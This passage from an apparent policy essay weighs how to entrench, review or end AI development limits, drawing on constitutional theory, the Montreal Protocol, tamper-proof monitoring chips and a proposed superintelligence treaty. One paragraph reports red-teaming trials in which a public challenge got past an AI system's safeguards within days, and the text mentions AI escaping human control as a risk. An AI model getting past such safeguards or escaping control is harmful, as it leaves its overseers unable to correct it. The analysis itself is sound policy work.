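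Entrenchment is easier to defend when repeal can't be undone. If Congress lifts a ban and a developer then publishes a dangerous model's weights, no later Congress can get them back. The majority that lifts the ban then takes a choice away from every later majority, so Klarman's principle gives some support to protecting the ban. Sweden's parliament has to approve a constitutional amendment twice, with an election in between. Congress could likewise vote twice, with an election in between, before lifting a ban on a kind of AI that nobody could recall once it was released. This resembles the compulsory delay that Waldron accepted as a protection against panic, and it still leaves the decision to a majority.

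### Why a later government would comply

A two-thirds clause works only if the people in power respect it. Levinson (2011) asked in *Parchment and Politics* what could bind a whole political community as the ropes bound Ulysses. The usual answer is institutions such as courts. Levinson replied that we would then have to explain why a popular president who is willing to ignore the constitution to fight a war would obey a judge who tells him to stop.

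Sánchez-Cuenca likewise thinks that commitments that consist of rules are never fully credible. Article 79 of Germany's Basic Law declares parts of the constitution unchangeable, but he points out that Germans could amend Article 79 itself, or abandon the whole constitution if enough of them wanted to.

An entrenched AI law would therefore last mainly because enough people wanted to keep it, or expected others to insist on it. That support might grow over time, since developers that had paid for testing centers would not want new rivals to avoid the expense, and insurers might come to rely on the test results to set premiums. But companies that sold useless tests would also defend the law, so its survival wouldn't prove it was worth having.

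Foreign governments have to make the same kind of prediction. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. American leaders may make this promise sincerely, but their successors may have other aims, a problem Patell and Guest call a "type shift". Leaders often keep public promises because breaking them would damage their reputations, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to gain. An adversary may therefore want much stronger assurances than a signed promise before it accepts limits of its own.

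### When a limit should end

Legislators can leave their successors more room by deciding in advance how a limit will end. They might set an expiry date, schedule a review, or state a condition for lifting it. Which they choose matters most if people still disagree about the limit when it is due to end or be reviewed.

| Way of ending | If nobody can agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry date | The limit ends | The danger may remain |
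| Scheduled review | The limit usually stays | The review may change nothing |
| Stated condition | The limit stays | Someone has to judge whether the condition holds |

An expiry date means that a rule's supporters must win the argument again to keep it. Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years in 1994, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. But a rule with an expiry date can still become permanent. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons had an initial term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

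Finke notes that an expiry date is easy to check and has plenty of precedents, but its arrival is little evidence that AI has become safe. Companies that expected a limit to lapse could spend its last year preparing to race, and they would know when to lobby against renewal. James Madison had a similar worry about laws in general. In a letter to Thomas Jefferson that Posner and Vermeule quote, he predicted "the most violent struggles" as the expiry date approached.

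Reviews are less disruptive, but opponents of change can often wait them out. NPT members meet every five years to review the treaty and have never amended it. A review has more effect if someone must publish evidence beforehand and legislators must vote on it.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* presented a well-known statement demanding a ban on the development of superintelligence until two conditions were met. Scientists would have to broadly agree that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the project would need "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that the supporters also included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety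 Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates. One signer, writing in Asia Times, contrasted the statement with a 2023 letter that requested a temporary pause.

The statement does not specify who decides whether its conditions have been met. Suppose 85% of engineers at AI companies think superintelligence can be built safely, but only 40% of independent safety researchers agree. Whether there is a consensus depends on whose views count. The engineers may know more about the newest systems, but they may also own shares that would rise if the ban ended.

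Public buy-in is hard to judge too. A poll quoted in a forum discussion, *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), found that 64% of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI at least until it is proven safe, while 5% supported the present fast and unregulated approach. If those figures are right, the condition was not met in the country polled in 2025. But a later poll showing 60% in favor would not clearly satisfy it, and approval in one country could not count as approval by people elsewhere who would face the same danger.

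Finke considers giving the scientific question to a council of experts. Governments might reject the council's answer because they weigh the risks differently. One might worry most about mass unemployment and another about AI escaping human control. Narrower questions would be easier to answer but might miss the danger. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. In a later challenge open to anyone, several people succeeded on all ten within five days, so a council that had relied only on the first experiment would have reached the wrong conclusion.

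Finke's own plan would begin an international limit on computing power before anyone has settled the conditions for relaxing it. A new organization would have five years to propose those conditions. If the member states could not agree on its proposals by then, they could extend the limit for two years or end it. A state could withdraw sooner in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months partly because that is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken so far.

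An expert council should be able to report that a system is still unsafe, but elected legislators should make the final decision and explain it if they disagree with the council. If the experts had the final say, they could keep a ban in place forever, even if a dissenter was right about the danger, because scientists can disagree for decades.

### Chips that enforce a commitment

Hardware could come closer than a court to physically restraining a developer, as the rope restrained Ulysses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors what the chip does. The second processor could stop a training run that exceeded a certain size. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could destroy the chip.

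An owner could commit its chips to a rule for a fixed period, with no way to cancel early. Suppose two rivals each promise not to train a model above some size for a year. Each could check that the other's chips had the restriction. Both could promise to renew a month before the end, so that each would have a month's warning if the other did not. This would suit conditional cooperators, who need to know that their rivals will comply. Petrie and colleagues think such devices are feasible but could take several years to develop.

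The same device could enforce a rule that its owner never accepted, because a government or group of governments could write the rule and require every chip to enforce it. Officials can decline to enforce a law when they notice that it has an absurd result, but the chip would keep applying its rule. If a limit on training size stopped researchers from building a model to fight a new disease, they would have to wait for whoever controlled the chip's software to change the limit.

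Petrie and colleagues would therefore make the rules updatable. A chip might need new software every three months, approved by several major states so that no single government could use the rules for its own ends. But suppose five governments must approve each update and one refuses. If the old rules continue, that government can keep a mistake in place. If chips stop working without the update, that government can threaten to shut down much of the world's AI.

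Third, the chips could fall back on a small set of permitted uses, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. Owners could still run small clusters, for example, or models that the governments had already approved as safe. This would limit the damage from a veto, but mistakes in the fallback rules would be hard to correct because owners would have little reason to install a stricter version. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also considers replacing unanimous approval with a supermajority and limiting what future rules may contain.

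Even these chips could not bind a powerful state forever, because it could start making ordinary ones. In a simple model that Petrie and colleagues report, states would tend to stay in such an agreement if cheating gave them no more than a 75% chance of winning an AI race, an uncoordinated race had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and winning was not much more than 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power. A rough calculation at those limits gives a similar result. If the existing balance is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0, a cheater can expect 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is hardly more than it already has. A government that thinks catastrophe very unlikely would expect more from cheating, so the chips would not resolve the disagreement about the danger.

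A short commitment that a developer chooses for itself raises few objections, because any mistake will end when the commitment expires. If governments impose the rules, the developer needs a way to appeal that can change what the chip does. Winning in court would help little if a foreign government could veto the software update.

### States that stay out of a treaty

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty binds the states that join it and creates no duties for other states without their consent. A developer in a country that does not join therefore answers mainly to its own government. Other governments can set conditions for selling AI in their territory, as the European Union does, or restrict what their own companies sell abroad, as the United States did when it cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June 2026.

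The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, dealt with both reluctant members and outsiders. If its members can't agree on a faster phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers, they can adopt one by a two-thirds vote, which also binds the members that voted against it. The two-thirds must now include majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. In practice, members have made these adjustments by consensus. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

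A member that lost such a vote could not complain that others had invented the procedure to defeat it, since it accepted the voting rule when it joined. It may also eventually leave with a year's notice. AI limits would need a similar way to change, because they would go out of date much faster than limits on refrigerants.

The protocol also required members to stop buying the controlled chemicals from countries that had not joined, and later to stop selling to them. A factory therefore couldn't escape the rules by moving to a non-member and exporting to members. But members could exempt a non-member that showed it was meeting the same limits. Developing countries that joined got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money from a common fund. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

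The trade measures were only part of the reason for this. Chemical companies had also found substitutes for many uses, so most countries could give up the old products without giving up refrigerators. A country that wants to build the most capable AI has no obvious substitute, so staying out may look more attractive to it.

The UN Security Council can bind states that have joined no relevant treaty, because UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions. In 2004 it required all states to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. In 2006 it imposed sanctions on North Korea after a nuclear test, although North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the NPT three years earlier. A decision takes nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of its five permanent members can veto it. The United States and China, which have the leading AI developers, are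 both permanent members, so the Council could not impose AI limits on either country over its objections, though it could impose them on Brazil.

### The proposed superintelligence agreement

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that would rely on the United States and China to restrain everyone else. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and would have to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would put any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in facilities open to inspection. They would also ban research that makes AI more capable, because better methods would otherwise make the limits on computing ineffective. The limits could last for decades.

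The authors admit that governments don't yet have the political will for this, and call their numbers best guesses. They estimate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. At the same efficiency, 10,000 of them would take little more than a day. The authors are concerned about outsiders because one well-equipped country outside the treaty could therefore do what the treaty's members had given up.

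| | Montreal Protocol | Proposed superintelligence agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who can tighten the main limits | The members, by a special majority if consensus fails | The United States and China, each with a veto |
| Trade with outsiders | Restricted, with an exemption for those that meet the limits | A presumption against selling them AI chips or the machines that make chips |
| Further pressure | No military measures | Sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military attack |
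| Leaving | A year's notice | A year's notice, and the state must give up or disable its large groups of chips |

A state that left would still face attack if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. The attacking government would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, limit harm to civilians, and take no territory. Members would agree not to treat an attack that met these requirements as aggression.

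An outsider has made no such agreement. The UN Charter generally forbids the use of force and recognizes a right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence could develop too fast for a state to wait for an armed attack before acting. But lawyers already disagree about how early a state may strike, and training a model is not an armed attack. Members could agree to give up their own right to complain about an attack, but that agreement would not remove an outsider's right to do so.

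The draft also leaves room for an arrangement short of membership. Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips, is not a member of the NPT but accepts international inspections of its nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. The agreement could offer this option to any outsider, as the Montreal Protocol did for nonmember states that met its limits.

### Whether such an institution would have the right to rule

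Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, offer a standard for judging bodies like this one. They argue that state consent is not enough, because many governments are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens. They don't require perfect justice either, since people disagree about what justice demands and need institutions in the meantime. *The politics of legitimacy* (2010), a critique of their standard, describes a widening gap between the power of international institutions and the justification for it.

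Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, a global institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states. It must respect basic human rights, do more good than the feasible alternatives, and follow its own rules. It must also give outsiders enough information to check its work and a real chance to get its goals and methods changed.

The proposed agreement might do well on benefits if the danger is as great as the proposal claims, but it does worse on most of the other criteria. Other democracies could join and suggest amendments, but the two governing powers could ignore their suggestions. All members could attend and be heard at a review every three years, but the review would not give them a vote. The plan to track AI researchers' employment and whereabouts would need strict limits to be compatible with the researchers' rights.

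The two leading powers, the United States and China, would also judge their own conduct. A surprise inspection would need approval from both, so the United States could block an inspection of an American laboratory. If China attacked a data center abroad, the same governing council would review whether the attack was justified, and China could veto a finding against it. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would watch each other, which might keep both countries honest about training but would not help a third country whose data center one of them had destroyed by mistake.

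Scher and colleagues gave the two countries this power because no agreement could work without them. That is a good reason to let each country veto new obligations for itself, but not judgments about its own misconduct. An independent panel could investigate attacks and publish its findings, and a vote like Montreal's could give other members some control over the limits.

### When pressure is justified

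Suppose India stays out of the treaty because its government thinks the danger is small. Indians had no vote on the treaty, so its members can't claim the authority of a fair election over them. But people in Kenya had no vote on India's decision to let the work continue, and an accident could harm them. The members can therefore appeal to Mill's principle about harm to others, provided that the work exposes people outside India to grave risk.

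Members may start by refusing to help a country that hasn't joined, such as India. A country doesn't usually wrong another by declining to sell it something. AI chips are different because a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones. If all those companies refuse to sell to India, it loses a whole industry, and members owe it a better reason than a preference for other customers.

They could meet that demand by offering chips to any country that accepts the same limits and inspections they do. A free rider would then lose the advantage of staying out, and a conditional cooperator would get the assurance it wanted. A government that thinks the limits are useless would still be under pressure, so it should be able to present its evidence to people who don't profit from excluding it. It should also be able to regain access to chips without changing its foreign policy or buying from a particular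 American company.

Imposing sanctions requires stronger evidence than refusing to sell dangerous equipment, because sanctions hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. Attacking a data center requires much stronger evidence than either. An attack will probably kill people and could start a larger war, and experts may disagree about whether the model in the data center was dangerous. Only proof of a grave and immediate threat, after other measures had failed, could justify an attack.

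Members would be using a safety rule to protect their lead if they denied chips to India while training larger models themselves, or if they still refused to sell after India accepted inspections. India might comply because it had no other supplier, but that would not give the members any right to its obedience.
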